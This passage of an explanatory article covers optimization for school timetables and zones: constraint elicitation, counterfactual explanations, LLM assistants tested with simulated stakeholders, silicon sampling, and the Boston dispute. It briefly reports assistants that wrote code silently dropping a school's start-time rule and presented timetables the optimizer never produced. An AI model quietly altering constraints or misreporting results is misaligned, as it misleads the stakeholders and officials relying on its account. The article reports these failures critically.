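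When the researchers began designing the boundaries, district stakeholders struggled to list every important constraint in advance, and missed some, such as highways and hills. A zone that is compact on a map can still have a highway through the middle, but people tend to think of this only when they see an example.

People also found it much easier to talk about limits than weights. Few can choose between a weight of 0.3 and 0.4 for a balanced mix of pupils, but many can say that no zone should be short of seats for more than 15% of its children. Jeloudar and colleagues therefore turned many of the district's goals into limits and built the following procedure around them.

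1. Begin with limits loose enough for the software to find a map.
2. Tighten them gradually until no map satisfies them all, and keep the last map that did.
3. Look at it, decide which limits to loosen in order to tighten others, and search again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software can find a map where at most 20% of children in any zone lack a seat and each zone's share of low-income pupils is within 15 percentage points of the district's. If staff keep the 15-point limit and tighten the seat limit, the software still finds a map at 15% but not at 12%. Staff who want to reduce the shortage to 12% now know that they must accept less balanced zones, and can ask for a map with limits of 12% and 18 points. Repeating this process produces a set of maps where tightening one limit would require loosening another.

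To choose what to measure, the district held focus groups with its placement office, the city's transit and children's agencies, the superintendent's cabinet, parent leaders and former assignment staff. Participants suggested changes to the maps and measures behind the 2020 policy. The search then produced 242 maps from 22 combinations of limits. A staff member reviewed them all and removed those with impractical shapes and those split by highways, parks or hills. Scores for diversity, proximity and predictability reduced the rest to 25.

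The software was quick enough for this. On a laptop-class processor, one iteration took about 11 minutes for a seven-zone map and 35 minutes for a 14-zone map. Jeloudar and colleagues also built a prototype that takes requests in ordinary language.

The limits applied to zones, but families experience schools, so the researchers simulated how families would choose schools within each map. Under the district's existing system, 18.5% of pupils from historically underserved racial groups would attend schools with a high concentration of poverty. A six-zone map reduced this to 15.7%, but an 18-zone map raised it to 22.3%. Anyone who looked only at the zones in the 18-zone draft would have missed the increase, because the zones met the limits on how far their mix of pupils could differ from the district's.

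The published results cover only the preferences of district staff. One staff member inspected the maps and removed those with zones that crossed highways. A parent might have removed others because of a junction or bus line the staff member didn't know about. The district had postponed the zones when Jeloudar and colleagues wrote, so no family had lived with any of these maps and no one could check what the inspection had missed.

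### Explaining what would have to change

A parent or principal who dislikes a draft usually wants to know why it treats their school as it does. Telling them that the optimizer found the lowest total cost is accurate but doesn't help them. Kurtz and colleagues propose a counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change to the model's numbers that would produce the result the person wants. For example, a food supplier left out of the United Nations' World Food Programme's plan could learn how far it would have to cut its price to be included.

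The original problem is to minimize ĉᵀx over plans x ≥ 0 that satisfy Âx ≥ b̂, where ĉ holds the costs and Â and b̂ define the constraints. The person names a set D of plans they would be happy with. The explanation is a new set of numbers (c, A, b) that puts the best plan in D and is as close as possible to the old set, allowing only changes that could really happen.

Several plans may tie for best, so Kurtz and colleagues distinguish a weak explanation, under which at least one of the best plans is in D, from a strong one, under which all of them are. Both appear too hard to compute for large problems. A relative explanation requires only that some plan in D meet a set target on the objective, and finding one takes about as long as solving the original problem. These results apply to linear models, whose quantities can vary continuously. Start times are chosen from separate slots, so a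 district could not assume that it would find a relative explanation as quickly.

A simpler method is to force the result the person wants and report what happens. Suppose the three-school district proposes plan 1, and the principal of B asks why B can't stay at 8:30. Only plan 4 allows this. It needs the same ten buses, but A and C would each move by two hours, raising the total change from two school-hours to four. A counterfactual answer would instead give how heavily the district must penalize moving B before the plan changes. If the district adds a penalty p for moving B, plan 1 scores 10 + 2w + p and plan 4 scores 10 + 4w, so B keeps its time once p is at least 2w. This means the district would have to consider B's move at least as bad as two more school-hours of change elsewhere.

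The principal can respond to that answer, for example by saying, "Half my teachers use a nursery that opens at 7:30." This is a reason to think the move is worse than it looks, and the principal might not have mentioned it without being told what the decision depended on. Kurtz and colleagues suggest using such explanations in negotiations between stakeholders for much the same reason. They also point out that the smallest change may be zero, because another plan with the desired property is equally good. A district that finds this should usually grant the request.

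Kurtz and colleagues tested how fast their method computes explanations, not whether people understand them or respond with new information. An explanation can also mislead, because it refers only to quantities in the model. A parent who learns that a school could keep its current hours if busing cost $40,000 less may start arguing about bus costs, when the real problem is that a six-year-old would be home alone from two o'clock. Whoever presents the explanation should also ask how the change would affect the family's day, and record any answer that the model doesn't represent.

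## Using language models to elicit constraints

San Francisco's searchable spreadsheet let officials try out timetables without waiting for researchers, but its tick boxes covered only the constraints that researchers had foreseen. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, accepts requests in ordinary words. When somebody objects to a draft, the language model can turn the objection into a change to the optimization model, run the optimizer, explain the new plan and ask what to change next. The language model and optimizer together, called an assistant here, do the work of the researcher who used to act as the intermediary between the district and the software.

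Drossman and colleagues built several assistants for their ten-school version of San Francisco and tested them in 3,488 simulated conversations. The results are encouraging for translation but provide much less evidence that an assistant can find a constraint nobody has modelled.

### From a remark to a constraint

Suppose a draft starts Everett Middle School at 7:50 and a parent there says, "Drop-off before 8 is tough for our family." The most structured of the assistants would handle the remark roughly like this:

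1. It works out what the remark rules out. Only one of the three possible start times is before 8, so the parent is objecting to 7:50. If the request is unclear, its instructions tell it to ask.
2. It calls a tool that forbids 7:50 for Everett. In the optimization model, the variable for "Everett starts at 7:50" must now be 0.
3. The optimizer solves the changed model.
4. A script turns the raw output into a readable line, such as "Everett MS: 8:40 AM".
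5. The assistant reports what it changed, the new timetable and its effect on the district, then waits for a reaction.

If Everett moved to 8:40 and every other school kept its draft start time, the average change from current start times would rise from 8.5 to 11.5 minutes. The largest group of students starting together would shrink from 2,565 to 2,537. The parent can immediately see how the request would affect other people.

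When a parent says early drop-off is "tough," they may mean it is impossible or merely annoying, but a hard constraint treats both the same. The constraint also omits the parent's reason. If early drop-off is tough because an older child has to be elsewhere at the same time, the real condition depends on both schools' schedules, and changing the other school's schedule could bring the problem back. An assistant meant to find constraints should therefore ask "What makes it tough?" even when the request is clear.

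### Simulated stakeholders with hidden preferences

Real people are expensive to recruit, and a researcher with a new assistant cannot count on getting the same people back for a fair comparison. Drossman and colleagues therefore had a language model play the stakeholders too. Each simulated principal, parent, administrator or transport coordinator had a private formula, called a utility function, for the value of any timetable:

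U = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃.

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. The first term, f₁, is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on when the stakeholder's own school starts. The second is 1 if the largest group of students starting together is below the stakeholder's limit, and 0 otherwise. The third works the same way for the average change in start times.

The researchers created 109 sets of weights and limits. They gave each set to four stakeholders, who spoke either vaguely or precisely and got either a yes-or-no verdict on each timetable or a breakdown of which wishes it met. Each of the 436 stakeholders talked to eight assistants. A conversation ended when the stakeholder had the best possible timetable or gave up, or after 20 turns. The experiment cost about $800 in language-model fees.

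In one conversation, for example, a simulated parent at Ortega pre-kindergarten wanted the school to start as early as possible, so the scoring gave 0.252 to a 7:50 start and 0.126 to an 8:40 start. It gave 0.416 for keeping the average change to 11.5 minutes and 0.332 for keeping the largest group below 2,500.

| Timetable | Ortega starts | Average change (minutes) | Largest group | Value to the parent |
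|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening proposal | 9:30 | 8.5 | 2,565 | 0.416 |
| After asking for the earliest time | 7:50 | 19.5 | 2,453 | 0.584 |
| After asking for less disruption elsewhere | 8:40 | 11.5 | 2,565 | 0.542 |
| Final | 9:30 | 11.5 | 2,453 | 0.748 |

No timetable could satisfy all three wishes, so 0.748 was the maximum score and the conversation counts as a complete success. The parent ended up with the 9:30 start they had objected to. That result is correct under this formula, which gives three-quarters of the weight to the district as a whole, but it would be bad for a real parent who has to leave for work at 8:30.

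Across all 436 stakeholders, the most structured assistant reached the best timetable in 65.1% of conversations, compared with 16.7% when it could reply only once. The opening proposal was already the best for 8.3%. A stakeholder expecting a conversation may hold something back in the first message, so Drossman and colleagues also told the stakeholders to put everything into one message. The success rate was then 26.3%, which is the fairer figure to set against 65.1%. (The paper's introduction attaches the 17% to this version of the test, but its results table does not.)

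The remaining gap seems to reflect simulated stakeholders learning which of their wishes were compatible. Drossman and colleagues interpret it more broadly, as people discovering their preferences by reacting to proposals, but every simulated stakeholder had its complete scoring table from the start and so could not discover a new wish.

### Free code or fixed tools

The four designs differ in how much structure the researchers supplied. The simplest resembles an ordinary chatbot. It has no information about the district and writes its own code. The second has written instructions (a prompt) describing the schools and a basic optimization model. The third adds the script that makes the optimizer's output readable. The fourth can't write code but has four tools, which fix or forbid a school's time, change the weight on a district-wide goal, put a limit on one of those goals, or remove an earlier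 constraint.

| Design | Best timetable reached | Average share of maximum value | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free code, no prompt | 31.4% | 0.81 | 8.8 |
| Free code with prompt | 50.2% | 0.84 | 6.3 |
| Free code with prompt and readable output | 54.8% | 0.88 | 6.1 |
| Fixed tools with prompt and readable output | 65.1% | 0.93 | 6.5 |

The transcripts help explain the differences. Without a prompt, the assistant often tried timetables one by one instead of building an optimization model, an approach that is barely workable for ten schools, let alone 133. Without readable output, it sometimes misread the optimizer's numbers and presented a timetable the optimizer had not produced.

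The errors in free code are more worrying because a stakeholder cannot see them. In one conversation, an assistant offered to let some schools go without a start time, to show the principal of Everett how tightly constrained the problem was. The principal agreed, and the assistant wrote code that exempted McCoppin pre-kindergarten from the rule that every school must have a start time. The fixed tools prevent this mistake because none of them can change that rule.

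The same restriction is a drawback when somebody raises a new kind of condition. Suppose two schools share a gym and must not start at the same time. With three possible start times, six of the pair's nine combinations are acceptable. The tools can restrict only one school at a time, so the assistant would have to, for example, fix one school at 7:50 and forbid 7:50 for the other. That leaves only two of the six acceptable combinations, and the optimizer may then report that no acceptable plan exists when one does.

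A fifth tool, for pairs of schools, would remove much of this problem, since single schools and pairs were enough to express everything the districts in Bertsimas and colleagues' work wanted. An assistant also needs a way to record requests that fit none of its tools. Otherwise it is likely to use the closest tool and change the request to fit, and a person who sees a new timetable will reasonably assume that it accounts for what they said. A log of requests the assistant could not express, which a modeller reads every week, might be its most valuable output.

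Drossman and colleagues repeated the comparison between the plainest and most structured designs with an older and a newer language model.

| Language model | Fixed tools | Free code, no prompt | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 34.4% | 11.0% | 23.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.1% | 31.4% | 33.7 |
| GPT-5 | 63.3% | 44.7% | 18.6 |

The gap in success rates widened and then narrowed, while the gap in average value shrank each time. The structured assistant did slightly worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.1, perhaps because the researchers had written its prompt and tools for GPT-4.1. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the table is poor evidence of how often a current chatbot would get the ten-school problem wrong. The researchers have published their conversations, utility functions and settings, so anyone can rerun the test for a modest sum. A district considering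 such an assistant should ask for up-to-date results.

### A perfect score for an unlawful timetable

The final timetable in the Ortega conversation starts Balboa High School and Everett Middle School at 7:50. Both start times violate the state law that prompted San Francisco to change its start times. The opening proposal also violates the law, because it starts Everett and Galileo High School at 7:50. The ten-school model allows all 59,049 possible timetables, but only 7,776 (13%) comply if the law covers all five schools that the paper lists as middle or high schools.

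The most important real constraint on San Francisco's timetable was missing from Drossman and colleagues' model. They had deliberately simplified the problem to study conversation, and the omission doesn't affect their comparison of designs. But no formula gave any stakeholder a reason to care about the constraint, neither party to the conversation mentioned it, and the assistant still scored 100%, so the score doesn't account for constraints missing from the model. A district could catch this kind of omission before talking to anyone by having the assistant list the laws and safety rules that might apply and having a person check the list.

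Needs specific to one family are harder to elicit. The simulated stakeholders gave realistic reasons for their requests, but the reasons had no effect on their underlying preferences. A principal might mention an after-school programme and a parent a morning routine when both had the same preference. In one example in the paper, an assistant asks a simulated principal good questions about shared bus routes, union rules and after-school programmes. A real principal might have answered that the after-school programme doesn't open until 2:30, but the simulated one had no such fact to give. Following up on people's reasons would not improve an assistant's score in this test, so a developer who tuned an assistant to score well could end up with one that doesn't ask.

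The simulated stakeholders were also unusually easy to serve, because they could check the exact value of any timetable and knew when they had reached the maximum. The success rate was 76.1% for those who spoke precisely and got detailed feedback, but 44.0% for those who spoke vaguely and got only a yes or no. Most parents are closer to the second group, though few could be sure even of the yes or no. GPT-4.1 played both sides in the main experiment, and two copies of the same model may interpret each other's messages better than they would a parent's.

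A better test of discovery would hide a fact that the formula leaves out. The researchers could give some stakeholders a fact such as "My sister collects both children, and she can't be at two schools at once", have them mention it only if asked about their day, and count how often the assistant finds it and records it correctly. This would still be a simulation, but it would reward the assistant for finding facts that stakeholders don't volunteer.

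Each simulated conversation also covered only one person's wishes. A district needs one timetable for everybody, and the experiment doesn't address what to do when people settle on different timetables.

### How well simulated residents stand in for real ones

If a language model could imitate residents accurately, a district might use it to guess what they would object to, including those who never answer surveys. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on opinion surveys, under the name silicon sampling. They tell the model to answer as, for example, a woman in her thirties, repeat this for many descriptions, and compare the results with real people's answers.

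Matching the overall totals turns out to be a weak test. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole people instead. They took two large surveys of US residents and 100 questions from each. For every real respondent, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar set of answers and measured how far apart the two were. Their measure is

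The ratio is the 95th percentile of distances from real people to the nearest simulated person, divided by the 95th percentile of distances from real people to the nearest other real person.

A value of 1 means the simulated group covers real people as well as another sample of real people would. The 95th percentile emphasizes the people the simulation represents worst, and these are the people a search for unstated constraints most needs to reach.

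Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the other, where lower is better. A simple program scored 1.16 and 1.25, even though it drew each answer separately from the real totals and so gave its simulated people no consistent views. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because it had access to the real answers. With stronger models, including the GPT-5 successor gpt-5.4, and longer reasoning, some results matched or beat the program's, but none matched those of a statistical method that also preserved the links between pairs of questions.

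Some of the language models simulated people who were too typical, with common combinations of answers but not the unusual ones. A simulation like this could miss a night-shift parent with no car and a child who needs a nurse at school. The surveys were about values and politics, so they can't show how often it would miss such a family, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better on childcare.

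Other research finds that simulations are less accurate for some groups than for others. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that simulated answers vary less than human ones and cluster around the views of younger, liberal people. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study in Singapore in which simulation was more accurate for "young, male, Chinese, and Christian" personas. Simulations may well be least accurate for the groups a district already hears from least.

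Language models also seem poor at predicting which groups a survey will under-represent. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), researchers asked a model to rank the groups that would be under-represented in an online survey after Hurricane Milton in Florida. Its ranking correlated only weakly with the actual gaps (0.12). The model correctly placed Hispanic residents near the top, but it ranked Black residents first, although their share of the sample was within one percentage point of their share of the population. A district can get a better answer by comparing its own survey responses with its enrolment records.

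Language models simulate people more accurately when they have more information about them. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* describes earlier work that gave the model information from a two-hour interview with each person. The model then reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as they repeated their own. This method would help a school district little, because the district could ask parents about the school day directly during such an interview.

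The problem extends to testing assistants. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) points to a persistent gap between simulated and real users that affects evaluations of AI agents. Simulated stakeholders are still an inexpensive way to catch an assistant that drops a school from the timetable, and they can suggest questions to put to real people. But a district should not count them as consultation. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which aims to make simulated respondents more coherent, warns that they must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

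### Use with real stakeholders

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published trial in which families or school staff used an assistant of this kind and researchers counted the constraints it found. The closest work is a prototype that Jeloudar and colleagues built for San Francisco's school zones. A few staff with strong data skills had used the team's earlier spreadsheet dashboard to choose maps, but when a wider group of staff tried it, most found it too complicated. In the prototype, a person types a request, a language model turns it into a new or changed limit, and the tool shows the redrawn zones. The researchers report that this sped up each round considerably because nobody had to wait for them. They leave testing with a broad range of people to future work.

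Jeloudar and colleagues add in a talk abstract that their approach has supported preliminary discussions of zone boundaries in the district. "Their approach" could mean the prototype or the maps and spreadsheets around it, and the abstract includes nothing about what anyone discovered.

The optimizer also needs the data that a plain-language request depends on. An assistant can act on "Don't run a highway through the middle of a zone" only if the optimizer has a map of the highways. A staff member had to check by eye for zone maps that broke this rule and remove them, which suggests that the optimizer had no highway map.

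The district has since moved away from zones. SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap* (2026) reports that staff reviewed several years of zone maps and found that even large zones could not guarantee every child a place close to home unless the district also moved some programmes. About 40% of elementary seats are in citywide or language programmes that are not tied to a neighbourhood. An assistant that could only redraw boundaries could not have granted a parent's request for a guaranteed place nearby, even if it understood the request well, and might have kept proposing new maps.

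At the same session in August 2026, the school board asked for a plan to reach families the district seldom hears from, including those who left and those who never applied. An assistant could take comments at midnight from a parent who can't attend a workshop, perhaps in that parent's own language, but the San Francisco experiments didn't test either use. Before the final vote in April 2027, the district plans to meet families in their schools and neighbourhoods, in many languages (SFUSD, 2026). Those meetings would be a good place to try an assistant alongside a human interviewer and compare what each finds.

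The board also asked staff to bring back what families had said in past years so that the district would not have to ask them again from scratch. A language model could help with this without simulating anybody. It can read thousands of old comments and minutes, pull out each request that looks like a condition on the plan, and list it alongside the optimizer's current constraints. Each entry should include the original words and a link to the source, so that a person can check that somebody made the request and that the optimizer's constraints still omit it.

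## Deciding which objections become constraints

A district that has searched its records, interviewed people and shown them drafts may end up with hundreds of demands, and no timetable will meet them all. It has to decide which demands bind the optimizer, which only add a cost and which to refuse. The work can go in this order:

1. Separate demands that rest on a legal duty or on somebody's safety from strong preferences.
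2. Choose for each demand whether it enters the model as a hard constraint, a penalty or a ranked priority.
3. Solve the model with the demand and without it. The difference is the demand's price.
4. If no plan satisfies every hard constraint, find a smallest set of demands that cannot all hold together.
5. Record each decision, who made it and why.

The first step takes some care because people often describe preferences as safety needs, and because a duty may require an outcome without requiring a particular time. For example, if one guard covers two crossings, the children need a guard at both. Either different start times or a second guard would achieve that.

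### Constraint, penalty or priority

Besides hard constraints and penalties, a district can use ranked priorities. *ASTOR* (2026), a study of how software translates people's preferences into optimization models, defines these as preferences that the district sorts into tiers and the optimizer handles in order. The optimizer first makes the plan's shortfall on the top tier as small as possible, then does the same for the second tier without worsening the first. It considers a basic objective, such as using fewer buses, last.

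Suppose plan P starts one school five minutes earlier than its families can manage and needs 100 buses, while plan Q avoids this and needs 120. If each early minute carries a penalty equal to w buses, the optimizer chooses P when 5w is less than 20, or w is below 4. If avoiding the early start is the top priority, the optimizer chooses Q, and would do so even if Q needed 500 buses. A priority therefore suits a demand that the district would never trade for money but can't promise to meet in full. If the district made such a demand a hard constraint and it couldn't be fully met, the optimizer would find no acceptable plan.

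*Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi, 2026) describes how a water utility in Suita, Japan, made these choices for a roster of 14 staff, in use since May 2026. The department required one manager to be present every day and made a second only a target. The penalty weights came from repeated trial runs and consultation with the employee who prepares the rosters. The penalty is 1 for a missing second manager and 400,000 for each unit of excess inequality in monthly holidays off, so in practice the weights work almost like a ranking.

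The Suita program also reads a file of requested days off, but no constraint or penalty uses it. Kobayashi and colleagues disclose this, but anyone who saw only the list of input files would probably assume that the requests affect the roster. The program does account for leave that staff enter as a fixed event.

Very large weights can also fail for numerical reasons. Banerjee and Smilowitz (2018), in *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem*, tried to imitate a ranking with weights that shrank steeply from one school to the next. The solver returned a timetable for 15 schools as optimal when a better one existed, because the smallest weights were negligible next to the largest. Solving the tiers one at a time avoided the problem.

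### Six demands on six schools

In a hypothetical district, high schools A and B, middle schools C and D, and elementary schools E and F each need ten buses. Schools can start at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, and a bus can serve one school in each slot, so the district needs ten buses for each school in the fullest slot. Stakeholders make their demands one at a time.

| Demand | Fewest buses with this and all earlier demands | Fewest buses if the district drops only this one of the six |
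|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – |
| 1. A and B don't start at 7:30 (state law) | 20 | 30 |
| 2. E and F don't start at 7:30 (dark bus stops) | 20 | 20 |
| 3. E and F don't start at 9:30 (parents' work) | 20 | 30 |
| 4. A doesn't start at 9:30 (pupils' jobs) | 30 | 30 |
| 5. C stays at 8:30 (staff childcare) | 40 | No plan |
| 6. A and E start at different times (shared crossing guard) | No plan | 40 |

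The first three demands require no extra buses when they arrive because the district can still put two schools in each slot. Once the fourth and fifth are also in force, the district needs 40 buses, and dropping demand 2 alone would bring the number back to 20. So demand 2 adds either no buses or 20, depending on what else the model contains.

If a district counts the extra buses each demand requires as it comes in, later demands will seem to require more. In this example, the pupils with jobs and the staff at C would seem responsible for the whole increase. It is fairer to start from the full list and drop one demand at a time, keeping the rest, although the savings don't add up to the total increase. Dropping each of the first five demands this way saves 10, 20, 10, 10 and 10 buses, which sums to 60, but the five together add only 20.

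### Finding the demands that conflict

With all six demands in force, the optimizer reports only that no plan exists. A simple, long-established method can find the reason, and *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) applies it to satellite schedules. The analyst removes one demand and solves again. If there is still no plan, that demand stays out. If a plan appears, the demand goes back in. After each demand has been tested once, those that remain cannot all be met together, but dropping any one of them would resolve that conflict.

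In the example, the method removes only C's demand. The first four demands leave 8:30 as the only possible time for both A and E, and the sixth means they can't share it. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) also lists the reverse method, which starts with no demands and adds them until no plan exists.

Removing any member of a conflict found this way resolves it, but a smaller conflict may exist. Suppose the example district also has only 30 buses. The first five demands need 40, so together with the fleet limit they form a second conflict, with six members instead of five. The order of removal determines which of the two the method returns. Finding the smallest conflict is computationally hard in general. Fischetti (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*,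 tested a new method on 30 models with up to 1,000 removable elements, and its lower bound matched the size of the smallest conflict it had found in only about half of them. A short conflict is usually good enough for a district, provided it runs the search again after resolving that conflict, in case there are others.

The smallest set of conflicting demands also differs from the smallest set to give up. The conflict over A and E has five demands, and withdrawing any one resolves it. The last column of the table shows what the district would pay after each withdrawal. The cheapest choice is to let E and F start at 7:30, which needs only 20 buses but puts six-year-olds at bus stops in the dark. The software cannot determine that this is worse than a late start, so the district has to separate out legal duties and safety first.

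That leaves the district three options. It can hire a second crossing guard and run 40 buses, let A start at 9:30 and run 30, or let an elementary school start at 9:30 and run 30. If it takes the last option, turning demand 3 into a penalty is better than deleting it, because the optimizer can then start E at 9:30 and keep F at 8:30, still with 30 buses, so the late start affects only one school's families. Khan searches for such remedies by listing what the operators can change, giving each change a weight, and finding the combination with the lowest total weight that makes the request possible.

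Some systems have a fallback for when no plan exists. Suita's system solves the model a second time, with a penalty of one billion for every missing weekly day off. When Kobayashi and colleagues tested moving a monthly meeting from Thursday to Monday, no acceptable roster existed. The second run produced one in which five people each lost a day off in one week of September. That roster is much more useful to a manager than an error message, but the designers had decided in advance to relax the rule on rest days rather than the one on staffing levels.

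Other rostering systems handle that choice differently. The nursing-home software of Suenaga and colleagues first relaxes the longest shift patterns it has learned. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* attributes some impossible rosters to head nurses' idealistic staffing requirements. Its software has an option to soften hard rules, and it squares the size of each violation, so being two nurses short counts four times as much as being one short. Whoever approves such a fallback should know that they are deciding who loses when demands conflict.

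People whose requests a district refuses will want a reason, and a plausible guess can be wrong. In Khan's test on one satellite schedule, a separate program that worked out reasons afterwards named a factor that wasn't the cause in 29% of cases. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, warn that a language model may declare a request impossible when it isn't. Their method turns a person's "why not?" into a constraint and has a solver find the conflict before a language model puts the result into ordinary words.

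### What stability and satisfaction cost

Banerjee and Smilowitz express the price of a fairer plan as a proportion of the best achievable cost:

price = (cost of the fairer plan − lowest cost) ÷ lowest cost.

Moving from 30 buses to 40 to satisfy one more demand therefore takes a third more buses. Their results suggest that limiting changes to start times sometimes requires no extra buses. They generated ten random versions of a district with 15 schools, based on data from a real one, with current start times of 8:15, 8:45 and 9:20. Minimizing only the number of buses changed start times by an average of 30 minutes. When they kept the number of buses the same and minimized total change, the average fell to 17 minutes. The real district is compact, and no school's start time could move by more than 65 minutes, so a sprawling city might see less improvement. Even so, a district that hasn't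 run this test can't claim that limiting changes is too expensive.

For Boston's schools, Bertsimas and colleagues plotted the number of buses against a preference score, the average of the rescaled survey ratings for each school's assigned start time, with parents' answers given twice the weight of staff answers. The plot covers scores from about 35% to 55% and fleets from about 400 to 800 buses. Each additional point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and, according to the paper, cost tens of millions of dollars. The dollar figure looks high, since the same paper values 50 buses at almost $5 million a year.

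The district stopped pursuing the score because any start time would have had critics at every school. Only 17% of parents at Boston Renaissance, an elementary school that started at 7:30, named that time as their favourite, but no other time would have pleased everyone. By contrast, Bertsimas and colleagues found that Boston could reduce both early high school starts and late elementary dismissals at little or no cost.

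The curve is a good reason not to pursue average satisfaction, which Robertson and Salehi argue is a doubtful measure of fairness anyway. But it doesn't justify ignoring disruption, which the ratings largely left out. In the paper, Boston with improved routes needed 530 buses for its existing start times and 450 for the timetable that used the fewest. Keeping every school's start time would therefore have required at most about 80 extra buses, and any looser limit on change would have required no more than that. Boston's other goals would have raised the number, since they required some schools to change times. A curve of buses against minutes of change would have shown the School Committee the options in between, but the designers' paper doesn't include one.

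### Safeguards in 5,040 school-closure plans

Chrzan and Pearman (2026), in *A Sandbox for Hard Choices*, measured the trade-offs of a safeguard for disadvantaged pupils in a different kind of decision, choosing which schools to close. Their data come from a large urban district, apparently San Francisco, since one data note credits SFUSD's files. They varied seven rules, such as the longest acceptable journey to a new school, and ran all 5,040 combinations of settings. For each combination, software went down a list of schools and selected those the rules allowed it to close, until it reached a target for savings or surplus seats.

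The safeguard applied to six groups, including Black pupils, pupils from low-income families and pupils in special education. It was meant to keep each group's share of the pupils in closed schools within 3.5 percentage points of its share of all pupils in the district. The table shows average effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much results varied between scenarios. Positive numbers are improvements.

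| Rule | Proportionality | Savings | Surplus seats removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard for disadvantaged groups | +1.0 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| Close one school in every region before a second in any | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Send pupils only to schools with better academic results | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Consider the smallest schools first | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.49 |
| Rank schools by a combined score that includes equity | +0.13 | +0.12 | +0.11 |

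The safeguard worked as intended, but with major drawbacks. Two other rules that sound protective made results worse on every measure. One required receiving schools to be better, which presumably left few places to send pupils. The other strictly capped the number of schools that could receive a closed school's pupils, to keep classmates together. This cap also reduced savings and made closures less proportionate. A district that adopted either rule without running the model would have hurt the families it wanted to protect.

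The savings lost to the safeguard depend partly on the search method. The main text describes software that rejects a school if closing it would push the balance past the limit, but the appendix lists exceeding the limit as a reason to stop the whole run. If runs stopped there, they missed acceptable closures further down the list, and the savings from those closures were counted as a cost of the safeguard. An optimizer that searched for the best set of closures within the same limit might reduce that cost.

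Chrzan and Pearman also tested only one limit, 3.5 points, so their results don't show whether 5 points would have kept most of the fairness while giving up half as much. The combined score eases the trade-off only slightly, and its gains disappear once the district adds the safeguard. Chrzan and Pearman caution that none of these numbers will transfer to a district with different geography.

### Recording who decided

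Boston shows what happens without a proper record. Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review that administrators told the School Committee they had chosen their goals over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system." Officials had considered disruption and given it lower priority, but a reader of the technical appendix might conclude that they had overlooked it. Goodman's account doesn't mention any estimate of how many more buses minimizing change would have required or how much it would have reduced equity.

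A useful record of each demand includes its original wording, how it was modelled, what meeting it would cost on a stated date, and who would be worse off if the district refused it. It also includes which official decided and why. Refused demands should be recorded too, because a new bus contract or a different set of schools can make an expensive demand cheap. The modeller can fill in the cost, but setting a weight is a policy decision, so someone who answers to the public should make it.

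### The dispute over Boston's protest

The people involved in Boston still disagree about whether the protests of December 2017 corrected a mistake or blocked a fair reform. Bertsimas and colleagues wrote that an algorithm lets leaders base decisions on a standard the community has agreed on rather than the "political whims of special interest groups." They also called the protesting families' concerns legitimate and said the model can include them as objectives. So the designers seem to object to exceptions for the most vocal groups, since they were willing to add terms that apply to everyone.

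On the day the district withdrew the plan, The Boston Globe published an opposing opinion piece, *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017). Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts drafted it and Ito co-signed it. They blamed the political process that decided what to optimize.

Ito reconsidered about a month later, after meeting the designers. They showed a photograph of the protesting parents, nearly all of them white, in a district where white families made up about 15% of the public school population. The old timetable had mostly disadvantaged lower-income families. Ito came to think that the new one was much better for the majority, that families who stood to gain had probably paid less attention, and that the city had "caved". Ito didn't retract the point about officials choosing the goals. The two positions are compatible,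 because officials can be responsible for goals that were fair on the whole.

The photograph is weak evidence about who the plan would have hurt. It shows who had the time and confidence to attend, and the obstacles that keep low-income parents from meetings also make a 1:15 dismissal harder for them. Civil rights organizations representing the families who were supposed to benefit also opposed the plan, according to The Regulatory Review. Goodman faults the process because families could not try out the model before the vote and had no recourse afterwards. Goodman proposes a "due process tool" that would show a family how changing its own result would affect everyone else.

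The Boston Globe concluded in 2018 that the algorithm had done all the city could reasonably ask, and that the conflict was between people, although the computer had made it starker. Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, told the paper that the failed exercise was still worthwhile because exposing disparities is better than "continuing in ignorance."

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing two uses of a protest as evidence, to show that a plan has a particular effect and to show how much weight that effect deserves. A single objector is enough to show an effect, and it doesn't matter whether that person is rich or white, because whether the after-school programme is open at 1:15 doesn't depend on who raises it. A crowd is a poor guide to the weight an effect deserves, because the people in it chose to come. A district can therefore let any objection add a term to the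 model, and set the weight by counting the people affected across the whole district.

### Whose routine a change penalty protects

These views differ most in practice over the change penalty. It protects both the parent who has arranged two jobs around a 9:30 start and the school that has had the best slot since 1990 because nobody reviewed it. On the designers' view, the penalty is legitimate if it applies to every school and the community agrees its weight in advance. Ito's later position is a reason to keep the weight low, since a heavy penalty would have preserved most of an unfair timetable. The opinion piece implies that officials must choose the weight and answer for it. On Goodman's view, the public should weigh stability against equity, and even some people who would gain from change in the long run might choose stability.

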